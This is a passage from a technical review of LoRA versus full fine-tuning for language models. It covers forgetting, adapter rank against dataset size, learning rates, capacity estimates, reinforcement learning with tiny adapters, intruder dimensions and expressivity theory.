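The paper's other main finding, also in its title, is that LoRA forgets less. A model that changes less will naturally forget less, so forgetting is best compared between models that have learned the same amount.

In code pretraining, most of LoRA's advantage on the general tests disappears when the models are compared after learning about the same amount of code. After 20 billion tokens, the model with the rank-256 adapter scored 7.2 points higher on these tests than the fully fine-tuned one. But the fully fine-tuned model had already learned about as much code after 4 billion tokens, when its average on the general tests was 59.9%, only 1.8 points lower than the adapter's 61.7%.

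In mathematics pretraining, LoRA had no advantage over full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning learned far more mathematics and ended with practically the same average on the general tests, 61.8% compared with 61.6% for LoRA at rank 256. After 4 billion tokens, full fine-tuning was already better in both mathematics and the general tests than rank 256 was at the end of training.

LoRA did have a large advantage in code instruction tuning. The two methods' best scores were nearly identical, but at those points the model with the rank-256 adapter averaged 63.1% on the general tests and the fully fine-tuned model averaged 44.6%. LoRA also preserved more of the model's general ability than weight decay and dropout, two common ways of keeping a model from changing too much. The adapters also preserved more variety in the programs the model wrote for a given problem.

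Even this advantage may depend on the learning rate. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, point out that Biderman and colleagues compared the methods only at the rate where each learned best. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate also learns less and forgets less. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with each method at a range of rates, for one pass on the same mathematics questions, and plotted learning against forgetting at several stages of training. Full fine-tuning gave the better trade-off, since for any LoRA result, some fully fine-tuned model had learned at least as much and forgotten less. When they kept only the rate at which each method learned best, they reproduced Biderman and colleagues' result.

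That experiment leaves open whether a lower learning rate could remove the 18.5-point gap in code instruction tuning. Its only large model was trained on mathematics, where the two methods had differed in forgetting by less than a point after four passes in the original study. A lower rate should at least narrow the gap in code, since *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also finds that lower rates preserve more of what a model learned in pretraining. The paper recommends the smallest rate that doesn't hurt performance on the new task.

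A method can also forget less and still end up less accurate. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model learned several language tasks one after another. LoRA forgot less, but full fine-tuning finished with higher average accuracy (64.5% versus 59.5%) because it had learned each task better to begin with.

### Does mathematics need a lower rank because it is closer to the pretraining data?

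Biderman and colleagues suggest that LoRA does better in mathematics than in code because mathematical text has a larger share of English, which makes it a smaller shift from the pretraining data. If this explanation is right, a larger shift should require a higher rank.

The instruction-tuning results fit this idea. After four passes, rank 16 trailed full fine-tuning by 11.2 points in code and by 6.2 in mathematics.

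The pretraining results don't fit that explanation. An automatic language detector classified 99.7% of a large sample of OpenWebMath as English, yet rank 256 fell further behind full fine-tuning on this corpus than on Python code. All the adapters scored about 14% in code after the first 250 million tokens. If that is taken as the starting score, rank 256 achieved about two thirds of full fine-tuning's improvement in code. In mathematics it achieved about two fifths.

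In the earlier version of the paper, the gap between the two methods' best pretraining scores was larger in code (8.8 points) than in mathematics (4.3). That version's mathematics runs stopped at 8.6 billion tokens, and only they used the better scaling of α. The later version trained longer on mathematics and used the better scaling for code too, which reversed the order.

Pretraining shift seems to explain the forgetting. Full fine-tuning lowered the average score on the general tests to 54.5% when the data were Python code, but only to 61.8% when they were mostly English web pages about mathematics. By this measure, the code corpus was further from the model's earlier training, so it is hard to attribute the wider learning gap in mathematics to shift.

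A better explanation for the learning gap is the amount of data. The pretraining corpora had about 200 times as many tokens as the instruction sets. The gap between rank-256 LoRA and full fine-tuning also grew during training on OpenWebMath, from 3.1 points at 4 billion tokens to 4.2 at 8 billion, 8.0 at 16 billion and 9.1 at 20 billion. The text came from the same source throughout, so a difference between mathematics and the original pretraining data can't explain the growth. Later researchers have argued that LoRA falls behind when a dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity, which would fit this pattern.

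The code results are less clear on this point. At rank 256, the gap was 5.9 points at 4 billion tokens and 3.9 at 20 billion, a change too small to distinguish from noise on HumanEval. At rank 16, the gap grew from 6.4 to 10.1 points.

Instruction tuning and continued pretraining also differ in content, not just size. The mathematics questions used for instruction tuning were mostly rewritten versions of GSM8K's training problems, so they resembled the test questions. OpenWebMath, the continued pretraining corpus, includes university-level discussions that have little to do with grade-school word problems. A model may need fewer changes to learn a style of answering than to learn from such a varied corpus, even with equal numbers of tokens.

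Biderman and colleagues' second explanation for LoRA's good results in mathematics is that GSM8K may be too easy to measure what models learn from the more advanced mathematics in the training data. This could be true of instruction tuning, but after continued pretraining the test was clearly hard enough to show a difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. If it misses advanced mathematics that only full fine-tuning picked up, the true gap after continued pretraining is even wider.

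### Other evidence on shift and rank

A few months before the 2024 comparison, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), who later proposed MoRA, found that LoRA could need rank 256 to learn a new subject. In *Improving Domain Adaptation through Extended-Text Reading Comprehension*, they trained a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model on biomedical abstracts accompanied by questions and answers. Full fine-tuning raised its average on five biomedical tests from 46.0% to 59.5%. LoRA raised it to 50.1% at rank 8, 53.2% at rank 128 and 60.0% at rank 256.

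These abstracts are in English, so this is another case where a low rank wasn't enough even though the language was familiar. Placement also mattered. When Jiang and colleagues used rank 256 on only two attention matrices in each layer, the score was 53.6%. They attribute earlier failures of LoRA in specialist subjects to leaving out the feed-forward layers, an explanation that fits the memorization experiments with random strings and phone numbers.

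The jump between the two highest ranks is suspicious. Raising the rank from 8 to 128 added only 3.1 points, while doubling it to 256 added another 6.8. A gradual shortage of capacity wouldn't normally produce this pattern, but a learning rate that happened to suit rank 256 might. The result supports using a high rank in practice, but it doesn't show how much rank the subject requires.

LoRA can also fall behind full fine-tuning with very little data, so the amount of data doesn't fully explain the gap either. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to follow multi-step procedures in customer conversations. Full fine-tuning did better than LoRA at ranks 32 and 128 on every criterion. The gap was wider for insurance claims, with 2,700 training conversations, than for technical support, with 6,264. In insurance, another language model scored task success at 4.47 for full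 fine-tuning and 2.10 for rank 128. A few thousand conversations are unlikely to exceed the capacity of a rank-128 adapter. The procedures may require a kind of change that LoRA makes poorly, or the training settings may have suited full fine-tuning better.

The best support for a link between rank and shift from the pretraining data comes from images. In *Beyond Low-Rank Tuning* (2025), every task had only a few training examples. A low rank was enough when the images resembled those from pretraining, but on specialized images that didn't, LoRA kept improving as the rank increased.

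For language models, the evidence is more indirect. *PoLoRA* (2026) introduces an improved LoRA optimizer, the procedure that turns prediction errors into weight changes. It outperformed the standard optimizer by more when a small Qwen2.5 model learned Bengali, which is rare in that model's pretraining data, than when the model learned code, which is common there. This suggests that ordinary LoRA training becomes less efficient as the data get less familiar. But the comparison is about how fast the model learns, and a faster optimizer could help with unfamiliar data even if a low rank were enough to learn them.

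Testing whether distance from the pretraining data alone raises the rank a language model needs would require training the same model on equal amounts of text from several sources, ranging from familiar to unfamiliar, and tuning the learning rate separately for every rank. The untuned model's prediction error on each source would be a better measure of familiarity than the source's share of English. Biderman and colleagues' two corpora can't settle the question because they differ in subject, test and learning rate as well as in distance from the pretraining data.

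## Adapter size against dataset size: the Thinking Machines experiments

Biderman and colleagues compared a few fixed datasets, so the amount of data changed along with the subject and form of the text. John Schulman and colleagues varied adapter size and length of training more systematically in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025). They found that LoRA, when applied to all layers with a suitable learning rate, learns as fast as full fine-tuning until the adapter runs short of capacity.

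Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512. The main supervised runs made one pass over Tulu3, a collection of instructions and answers, or over part of OpenThoughts3, a collection of worked reasoning. For every condition, they tried a range of learning rates and plotted the lowest loss that any rate had reached at each step, so the curves compare the methods' best results.

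The experiments measured log loss, the average number of bits or nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits) that a model needs to encode each token. Log loss is much less noisy than a score on HumanEval's 164 problems because it uses every token. But it can hide a failure to learn new facts, which is what matters most here. If a new fact determines one token in a thousand, missing it has almost no effect on the average. Both datasets also mostly teach ways of answering and reasoning, so equal loss on them is weak evidence that LoRA can supply missing knowledge.

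### Slower learning instead of a floor

With full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA, the loss fell along nearly the same line, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. With lower ranks, the loss followed that line at first and then fell more slowly, and this slowdown came earliest at the lowest ranks. Thinking Machines Lab interprets the slowdown as the adapter running out of capacity.

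The low-rank adapters kept improving after that point, but more slowly. A full adapter may still improve by replacing less useful information with more useful information, though nobody checked this in these runs. On the smallest model, with 1 billion weights, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, which may be due to chance.

A LoRA step also takes less computation than a full fine-tuning step. For an N by N matrix, full fine-tuning needs about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers, and N² to work out how to change the weights. LoRA skips the last N² and adds about 6Nr for its own matrices. With N = 4096, that saves about a third of the work at rank 16 and a fifth at rank 256. An adapter can therefore do better than full fine-tuning for the same amount of computation, even if it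 does slightly worse for the same number of steps.

### Which layers the adapter covers

Adapters on the attention layers alone did clearly worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers alone, even with about the same number of parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-128 feed-forward adapter with 0.24 billion parameters outperformed a rank-256 attention-only adapter with 0.25 billion. Adding adapters to the attention layers as well as the feed-forward layers did not improve results further. The pattern was the same on a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward blocks for each token.

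This could be because feed-forward adapters store more per parameter, as Tan and colleagues found, but attention-only adapters also learned more slowly from a small dataset, where storage shouldn't have been a constraint. Thinking Machines Lab suggests another reason. A training step on one token changes the prediction of another roughly to the extent that the two require similar weight changes. The layers with the most parameters, which in these models are the feed-forward layers, contribute most to that similarity, so an adapter that covers them starts out learning much as full fine-tuning does.

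Many later researchers followed Hu and colleagues in applying LoRA only to attention matrices, so these results support Jiang and colleagues' view that some of LoRA's earlier failures came from the choice of layers to adapt.

### Batch size

On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, LoRA's loss was slightly higher than full fine-tuning's at a batch size of 32 (32 examples per weight update), and the gap shrank during training. At large batch sizes the gap persisted, and raising the rank didn't help. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to LoRA's training a product of two matrices, which behaves differently from training the original matrix. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so the gap mainly affects people who use large batches for speed.

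Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, found that batch size alone could change LoRA's accuracy by more than 10 points. They trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems and tuned the learning rate for each batch size. The smallest batch was not always the best. The best batch size hardly changed for ranks between 32 and 256, but larger datasets tolerated larger batches.

Larger batches mean fewer updates in one pass over the data, which explains some of the effect, but some remained when Lee and Lee kept the number of updates fixed. They compared only LoRA and two of its variants, so their results don't show whether full fine-tuning tolerates large batches better.

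### A learning rate ten times higher

Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. A fit to 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a ratio of 9.8. LoRA's best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

The scaling factor α/r explains why rank matters so little. The product BA is a sum of r simpler products, each made from one column of B and one row of A. At the first training step, the expected change is the same for each of them. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so the expected change to the weights doesn't depend on r.

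The tenfold ratio between the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning has no such explanation. A simple derivation gives a ratio equal to the model's width divided by 2α, which is 64 for a width of 4,096 and the α of 32 in these experiments. The ratio also depends on how LoRA is set up. In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, the two best rates coincided when B started at random values, A started at zero and the scaling factor was 1 at every rank. With the usual starting values and a scaling factor divided by the rank r, LoRA's best rate was more than ten times that of full fine-tuning.

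O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a ratio of about 33 in tests at the company Baseten. Two differences from the Thinking Machines Lab experiments would raise their ratio. First, their runs were short, with 5,000 examples each, and short LoRA runs need a higher learning rate because the adapter learns slowly at first. B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown. Second, they lowered the rate gradually during training, while Thinking Machines Lab kept it constant. When O'Neill and colleagues tried a constant rate with LoRA, it did much worse than the decreasing rate at their usual setting, but about equally well at a third of that setting.

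LoRA can perform much worse when it is given a learning rate that suits full fine-tuning. In one set of runs by Lee and colleagues, Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, solved 20.5% of mathematics problems after LoRA training at the best rate, but only 13.2% at a tenth of that rate. A variant called PiSSA scored 18.1% at the lower rate, apparently about five points better than LoRA. At its own best rate, PiSSA scored 20.7%, practically the same as LoRA.

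### How much of the gap tuning removes

Most of the reported differences between LoRA and its variants seem to disappear with tuning, as they did in Lee and colleagues' comparison. In an evaluation of 20 variants, He and colleagues likewise found that LoRA with suitable settings matched or beat most of them.

Two studies from 2026 address the same question about full fine-tuning. In Alderete and colleagues' prompt-safety test, the preset learning rates were four times too high for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. This lowered LoRA's accuracy by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, which explains why LoRA caught up once the researchers searched for better rates.

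In the broader Baseten study, O'Neill and colleagues trained nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights on four sets of customer data, using both full fine-tuning and rank-64 LoRA, with the learning rate tuned for each. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the untuned model. The average gap in loss shrank from 0.008 nats on the smallest model to 0.003 on the largest. The comparisons aren't independent, because they share models and data, but such a consistent result suggests that full fine-tuning has a real, though very small, advantage.

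Rank had a similarly small effect on two of the models. Loss was 0.006 to 0.010 nats higher at rank 8 than at rank 64, and rank 128 was hardly any better than rank 64, though O'Neill and colleagues didn't tune the learning rate separately for each rank. They also found that, among runs with the same model, data and method, those with lower loss did better on the customers' tasks.

These results make it likely that poor settings caused much of the reported shortfall on small instruction sets. They don't extend to billions of tokens of new text. Also, the Baseten training examples were answers that language models had drafted and revised until they passed an automatic check, so they may have contained little that was new to the models.

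### A budget in bits

If LoRA falls behind when the data exceed its capacity, rough estimates of both should predict when that happens. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, an estimate from Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, and that the loss on typical training text is about 1 bit per token. The table applies both figures to adapters on all the layers of a model the size of Llama-2-7B.

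| Rank | Trained parameters | Capacity at 2 bits each | Share of 100 million tokens | Share of 20 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 million | 80 million bits | 80% | 0.4% |
| 64 | 160 million | 320 million bits | 320% | 1.6% |
| 256 | 640 million | 1.28 billion bits | 1,280% | 6.4% |

The figures for models with 8 billion weights are about a tenth higher. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) lists 44, 174 and 696 million parameters for these ranks on Qwen3-8B.

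The budget correctly predicts that every adapter would fall short of full fine-tuning in Biderman and colleagues' continued pretraining. By this estimate, even the rank-256 adapter reaches its capacity after about 1.3 billion tokens. In the code runs, adapters of different ranks clearly differed in performance after the first billion tokens. In the mathematics runs, full fine-tuning's lead kept growing with more data.

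Comparing adapter size with dataset size also works for mathematics instruction tuning, with 103 million tokens. Rank 16 should have been slightly too small, and it trailed full fine-tuning by 6 points. Ranks 64 and 256 should have been large enough, and both came within about 2 points of full fine-tuning.

The budget fails most clearly on code instruction tuning. The dataset has 73 million tokens, and a rank-64 adapter should hold more than four times that many bits. Yet after four passes, rank 64 scored 8 points below rank 256 on HumanEval. That gap is only about 13 problems, or one and a half standard errors if the scores are independent. But rank 16 should also have been just large enough, and it scored 14 points below rank 256. Code should also have needed a lower rank than the other instruction dataset, because it has fewer tokens, but it needed a higher one.

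The budget doesn't predict how far an adapter will fall short of full fine-tuning either. By this estimate, the rank-256 adapter could hold about 6% of the code corpus, but it achieved roughly two thirds of full fine-tuning's improvement.

### Why description length overstates what a model must learn

The figure of 1 bit per token is an estimate of the dataset's description length, the number of bits needed to write the data down in full. If a sender and a receiver have identical copies of the pretrained model, the sender can encode the first batch of text using the model's predictions, and both can then train their copies on that batch. They repeat this for each later batch. The receiver can reconstruct every word from the messages, and their total length equals the total loss over the first pass.

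A model can do well on new text without being able to reproduce every word of its training data. Suppose its loss starts at 1.2 bits per token, falls steadily to 1.0 over the first 10 million tokens, and stays there for the remaining 90 million. The description length is about 101 million bits. Of these, 100 million encode details the model still can't predict at the end, such as which name appears in a word problem or which of two equally good phrasings the writer chose. The other 1 million or so reflect what the model learned that helps it predict later text.

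Thinking Machines Lab therefore treats description length as an upper limit on the capacity needed and leaves the actual requirement as an open question. Full fine-tuning shows that this limit can be loose. At 2 bits per parameter, Llama-2-7B's weights hold about 13 billion bits in total, less than the 20 billion in the code corpus, and they already store what the model learned in pretraining. The model therefore couldn't have memorized the whole corpus during full fine-tuning, but it still learned a lot from it.

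This makes a lack of storage a less likely explanation for the code instruction tuning result, because the adapter needed even less space than the budget assumes. The budget's estimate of what the adapter could hold is more likely to be the problem. It assumes two bits per parameter, which a network can hold after seeing each fact about 1,000 times, but Biderman and colleagues made at most 16 passes over the instruction data. A rank-64 adapter may have had plenty of room but learned too slowly, either because of its settings or because it had too few independent directions.

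### Reinforcement learning needs very little capacity

Reinforcement learning gives a model much less information than supervised training, which provides information with every token. In policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, the model writes a whole answer, called an episode, and then receives a reward. The reward shows only whether the answer was right, which is roughly one bit of information.

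Thinking Machines Lab makes this argument more precise. The weight update from an episode is G = S × Adv. S is the direction that would make the written answer more likely, and Adv, the advantage, is a single number that measures how much better than average the reward was. S depends on the model and on what it wrote, but not on which answers are correct. All the information about the reward rule R therefore has to pass through Adv:

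I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv)

The left side is the information the update carries about the rule, given the training so far. The right side is the entropy of the advantage, which is about one bit when answers are either right or wrong. If the model never earns a reward, the entropy is zero and the model learns nothing, as happened with the eight-digit secret codes in Tan and colleagues' experiment.

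One of the mathematics runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, enough to store 6 million bits. Consistent with these estimates, rank 1 matched full fine-tuning on two sets of mathematics problems. On a harder set with Qwen3-8B, adapters of different ranks learned at almost the same pace as full fine-tuning.

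Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to repeating these experiments, reports the same result on SmolLM3-3B, another small model. Over 500 steps, the rewards with a rank-1 adapter followed those of full fine-tuning. The learning rate for LoRA was again ten times that for full fine-tuning. This comparison uses training rewards, so it doesn't test the models on new problems.

In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Stanford student Mark Gernitis tested whether richer rewards require a higher rank. The model received a reward for each answer, each reasoning step or each token. Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning in all three cases, and with per-token rewards it scored 42.7% against 42.0%. Gernitis concludes that the argument from bits is wrong, but the runs were too short to show this. A rank-1 adapter on this model has about 1.1 million parameters and should hold about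 2.2 million bits. The runs produced at most 2.5 million tokens, which at one bit per token is barely enough to fill the adapter.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* that rank 1 was not enough. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics and averaged its scores on six tests. Full fine-tuning reached 44.9% and LoRA at rank 32 reached 42.5%, but LoRA at rank 1 scored 40.5%, the same as the model before this training. All the methods shared one learning rate, though, and the only other rates they tried for LoRA were lower. If LoRA needs a rate ten times higher than full fine-tuning does, this comparison put it at a disadvantage.

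Runs with more capacity can even do worse. When Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems, accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1, 77.3% with full fine-tuning and only 4.7% at rank 128. The first two results are practically equal, since repeated runs of full fine-tuning varied by more than 7 points. The failure at rank 128 probably comes from the training settings, because all the ranks shared one learning rate and Thinking Machines Lab saw no such failure with the same base model. Too little capacity can't be the cause, since rank 1 has less.

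The smallest update so far is much smaller than a rank-1 adapter. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a few numbers that control fixed changes throughout the model, much as in the intrinsic dimension experiments. With 13 such numbers, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, while supervised training reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that in supervised training the model has to learn irrelevant details of the example answers along with the useful parts, while in reinforcement learning the reward indicates what matters.

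Some of that gain may be due to answer format, because the same untrained model scored 88% on GSM8K in another evaluation that they cite. The model probably also had most of the mathematics it needed. In Gernitis's experiment, the untrained model solved 54% of problems when given four tries at each, and after training with a reward for each answer, it solved about as many on the first try. A tiny adapter can make a model use such abilities more reliably, but storing facts the model has never seen is a much larger task.

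## What the updates look like inside the weights

LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning in some cases that a lack of storage doesn't explain. The other possible cause is that new knowledge requires a high-rank change to the weights, and LoRA's updates span too few directions to make one. Researchers have looked for evidence of this by decomposing the weight updates after training. Full fine-tuning does make high-rank changes, but that is weaker evidence for this explanation than it seems.

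### Taking a matrix apart

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces. Each piece responds to one input direction and produces one output direction. These directions are called singular vectors, and the piece's strength is called its singular value.

Take the matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its SVD is

M = 3P + 1Q

where every entry of P is ½, and Q has ½ on the diagonal and −½ elsewhere. The first piece, 3P, turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3) and ignores (1, −1). The second piece, Q, leaves (1, −1) as it is and ignores (1, 1). The rank of a matrix is the number of pieces with a singular value above zero, so M has rank 2.

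The squared singular values, 9 and 1, add up to 10, the sum of the squared entries of M. The first piece therefore accounts for 90% of the matrix's variance, also called its energy. Keeping only that piece gives the closest rank-1 matrix to M, which has 1.5 in every entry. But this matrix turns (1, −1) into (0, 0), so a task that depends on the difference between the two inputs depends entirely on the missing 10% of the variance.

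### The rank of a full update

Biderman and colleagues subtracted Llama-2-7B's original weights from its weights at eight points during full fine-tuning on code, from 250 million to 20 billion tokens. For each weight matrix, they counted the singular components needed to explain 90% of the variance in the difference. At 250 million tokens, the count was already 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter, and it grew with further training. It was higher in feed-forward layers than in attention layers, and lower in the first and last layers than in the middle. One attention matrix needed more than 1,500 of its 4,096 components.

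A high count can come from noise rather than learning. A 4096 by 4096 matrix of independent random numbers needs about half of its pieces, or roughly 2,100, to reach 90%. Training on randomly drawn batches adds noise at every step, so much of the measured rank could come from changes that do nothing useful. Biderman and colleagues show that adding weak random noise to a matrix produces a similar pattern of singular values. The count's growth during training could come from either source, because longer training brings both more to learn and more noise.

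They also acknowledge that a low-rank solution may exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't find it, and that reproducing full fine-tuning's weights may take a higher rank than doing the task. Their rank-256 adapter achieved about two thirds of full fine-tuning's improvement in code, so most of that improvement didn't require a rank in the thousands. They reported this analysis only for code pretraining, although the clearest gap between the methods was in mathematics pretraining.

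### Intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning, in RoBERTa models they trained themselves and in models that Biderman and colleagues had released. Full fine-tuning barely changed the singular vectors with the largest singular values, but after LoRA, some of these vectors resembled none of the original ones. They call these new vectors intruder dimensions.

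The definition uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A singular vector y of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if

max cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the maximum is over all singular vectors xᵢ of the original matrix and ε is a chosen threshold. It may seem odd that a vector can differ from all of the xᵢ, since together they span the whole space. In two dimensions, a direction always has a similarity of at least 0.71 with one of them. In 4,096 dimensions, the best match can be as low as 1/√4096, or about 0.016.

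To count intruders, their algorithm computes the singular vectors of a weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. It takes the strongest ones from the fine-tuned matrix, usually ten, and counts each one whose similarity to every original singular vector is below ε. A model's total is the sum over its weight matrices.

Llama-2-7B had intruders after LoRA training at ranks up to 256. When trained on mathematics at rank 2,048, it had none and looked much like the fully fine-tuned model. Full fine-tuning almost never produced intruders among the ten strongest directions, even with a generous threshold for counting them.

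A low-rank update has to fit its whole effect into a few directions, so each has to be strong. LoRA's matrix A also starts at random values, and a random direction in a large space is nearly perpendicular to each of the pretrained matrix's singular vectors. A strong enough update in such a direction creates an intruder dimension.

The outcome depends on the training settings as well as the rank. Higher learning rates produced more intruders, and training only B while keeping A fixed produced fewer. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained adapters of rank 768 on RoBERTa, whose attention matrices are 768 by 768, so the adapters could represent any change to them. They then measured the updates' effective rank, which gives weak directions less weight than strong ones. It stayed below 50 when α was 8 and rose above 100 when α was twice the rank, while full fine-tuning exceeded 400. LoRA's updates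 can therefore be concentrated in few directions even when its rank allows many more.

One result weakly suggests that learning from unfamiliar data requires new directions. When Shuttleworth and colleagues counted intruders among all the directions instead of the top ten, full fine-tuning on code instructions had about as many as LoRA. They attribute this to the large shift from ordinary language to code. But the released models' names show that the code model was trained at five times the learning rate of the mathematics model, and the higher rate may have produced the intruders instead.

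### Shrinking the intruders

To find out whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened them after training. In each matrix with an intruder, they multiplied the singular value of the strongest one by a factor λ:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here W₀ is the original matrix, ΔW is the update, and σuvᵀ is the intruder's component. At λ = 1 nothing changes, and at λ = 0 the component disappears. Forgetting is measured as the increase in prediction error on text like the pretraining data. The table shows how weakening the intruders changed accuracy and forgetting in Llama-2-7B after instruction tuning with LoRA, as percentages of their values before weakening.

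| Adapter | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, rank 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Mathematics, rank 64 | +0.3% | −14.2% | −5.8% | −29.1% |
| Mathematics, rank 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Code, rank 16 | −0.1% | −13.2% | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| Code, rank 64 | +0.3% | −4.3% | −5.0% | −12.7% |
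| Code, rank 256 | −0.9% | −7.0% | −4.3% | −12.8% |

Mild shrinking hardly affected accuracy on the task and undid some of the forgetting. As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened original directions of similar strength in the RoBERTa models. This increased forgetting and hurt accuracy more, so the benefit doesn't come from weakening just any strong direction.

This is good evidence that intruders cause some of LoRA's forgetting, but it doesn't establish the paper's stronger claim that the forgetting is vastly localized to them. Mild shrinking removed only 4% to 28% of the forgetting in these models. The full share due to intruders could be larger, since the intervention changed only one intruder per matrix. But full fine-tuning usually causes more forgetting than LoRA while adding almost no strong intruders, so forgetting must also have other causes.

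The learning rate affects both the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting. Across a set of RoBERTa runs at different rates, the two had a rank correlation of 0.97. At high rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. The number of intruders had no clear relation to accuracy on the task.

Intruders do hold part of what the model learned, however. In RoBERTa fine-tuned with a rank-1 adapter, reducing them to a tenth of their strength lowered accuracy by 18.7% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. If the model had learned a new fact, an intruder might hold that fact, and shrinking the intruder might erase it. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested only skills such as classifying sentences, solving mathematics problems and writing code.

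### Several tasks in a row

LoRA's advantage of forgetting less can disappear when a model learns one task after another. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six language tasks in sequence. After each task, they merged the adapter into the model's weights and started a new adapter for the next. To measure what the model still knew, they retrained only the final classification layer for each task and tested the model on that task.

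LoRA and full fine-tuning performed equally well on the first task, but LoRA models then lost earlier abilities faster than fully fine-tuned ones at every rank, and fastest at the lowest ranks. Each task added intruder dimensions, which accumulated. Full fine-tuning largely preserved the original directions throughout.

The sequential study mentioned earlier in connection with code and mathematics found the opposite, with LoRA forgetting less, so the result evidently depends on the setup. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping a separate adapter for each task, which avoids the accumulation. This works when the user knows which task a request belongs to, but it is less useful for a stream of new facts, where a single question may draw on several updates.

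Another approach is to steer the adapter away from harmful directions during training. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, first estimate how sharply the error on older kinds of data would rise if each adapter parameter changed. They then penalize movement in the most sensitive parameters:

new loss = task loss + (λ/2) × Σ sᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ is an adapter parameter, θᵢ⁰ is its starting value, sᵢ is its estimated sensitivity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the simplest of three versions. The original pretraining data are usually unavailable, so the method uses a small substitute sample. When Sliwa and colleagues trained a Llama model on mathematics, the method gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than the alternatives they tried. Sensitivity indicates harm more directly than novelty does, because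 a new direction does no damage if older inputs never activate it.

### What a given rank can represent

Theory can address whether a suitable low-rank update exists, which an experiment with one training method can't. In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and Lee (2023) ask what rank LoRA needs to turn a frozen model into a given target model.

Their simplest case is a network with L layers and no nonlinear functions, so that it amounts to multiplying L matrices. Let E be the difference between the target matrix and the product of the frozen ones. With a rank-R adapter on each layer, and under mild conditions, the smallest possible error is

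σ_(RL+1)(E)

which is the first singular value of E that the adapters can't cover. The ranks of the adapters add up across layers, so the error is zero once RL reaches the rank of E.

The matrix M from above shows how this works. Suppose the frozen network has two layers that leave their input unchanged, and the target adds M to that result. M has rank 2, but two rank-1 adapters are enough, because

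(I + 3P)(I + Q) = I + 3P + Q = I + M

where I is the matrix that changes nothing. One layer supplies the first piece of M and the other supplies the second. The cross term 3PQ vanishes because P and Q respond to perpendicular directions. A high-rank change in the overall computation therefore doesn't always require a high-rank change in any one layer.

For ordinary nonlinear networks, Zeng and Lee prove that LoRA can reproduce any smaller target network if its rank is at least the frozen model's width times the ratio of the target's depth to the frozen model's depth. For transformers, a rank of half the embedding size is enough to reproduce any target of the same size, again under mild conditions. The embedding size is the length of the vectors that pass between layers, so for a model with 4,096-number vectors, that rank is 2,048. At that rank, A and B together have as many entries as the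 4,096 by 4,096 matrix they adapt, so LoRA no longer saves any parameters.

This guarantee covers every possible target, including models unrelated to the frozen one. A fine-tuned model stays much closer to its starting point and may need a far lower rank. The theorems also establish only that a suitable adapter exists, not that training would find it or that a limited dataset would be enough to identify it.

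### How much data a given rank needs

*Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (Arunan, 2026) analyzes the adaptation of a single d by d matrix with n training examples. If the adapter's rank r is at least r\*, the rank of the best possible change, the expected error exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to rd/n, apart from a logarithmic factor. More data reduces this excess, and unnecessary rank increases it because the adapter fits noise in the extra directions. With d = 4,096 and n = 10,000, rd/n is about 3.3 at rank 8 and 26 at rank 64.

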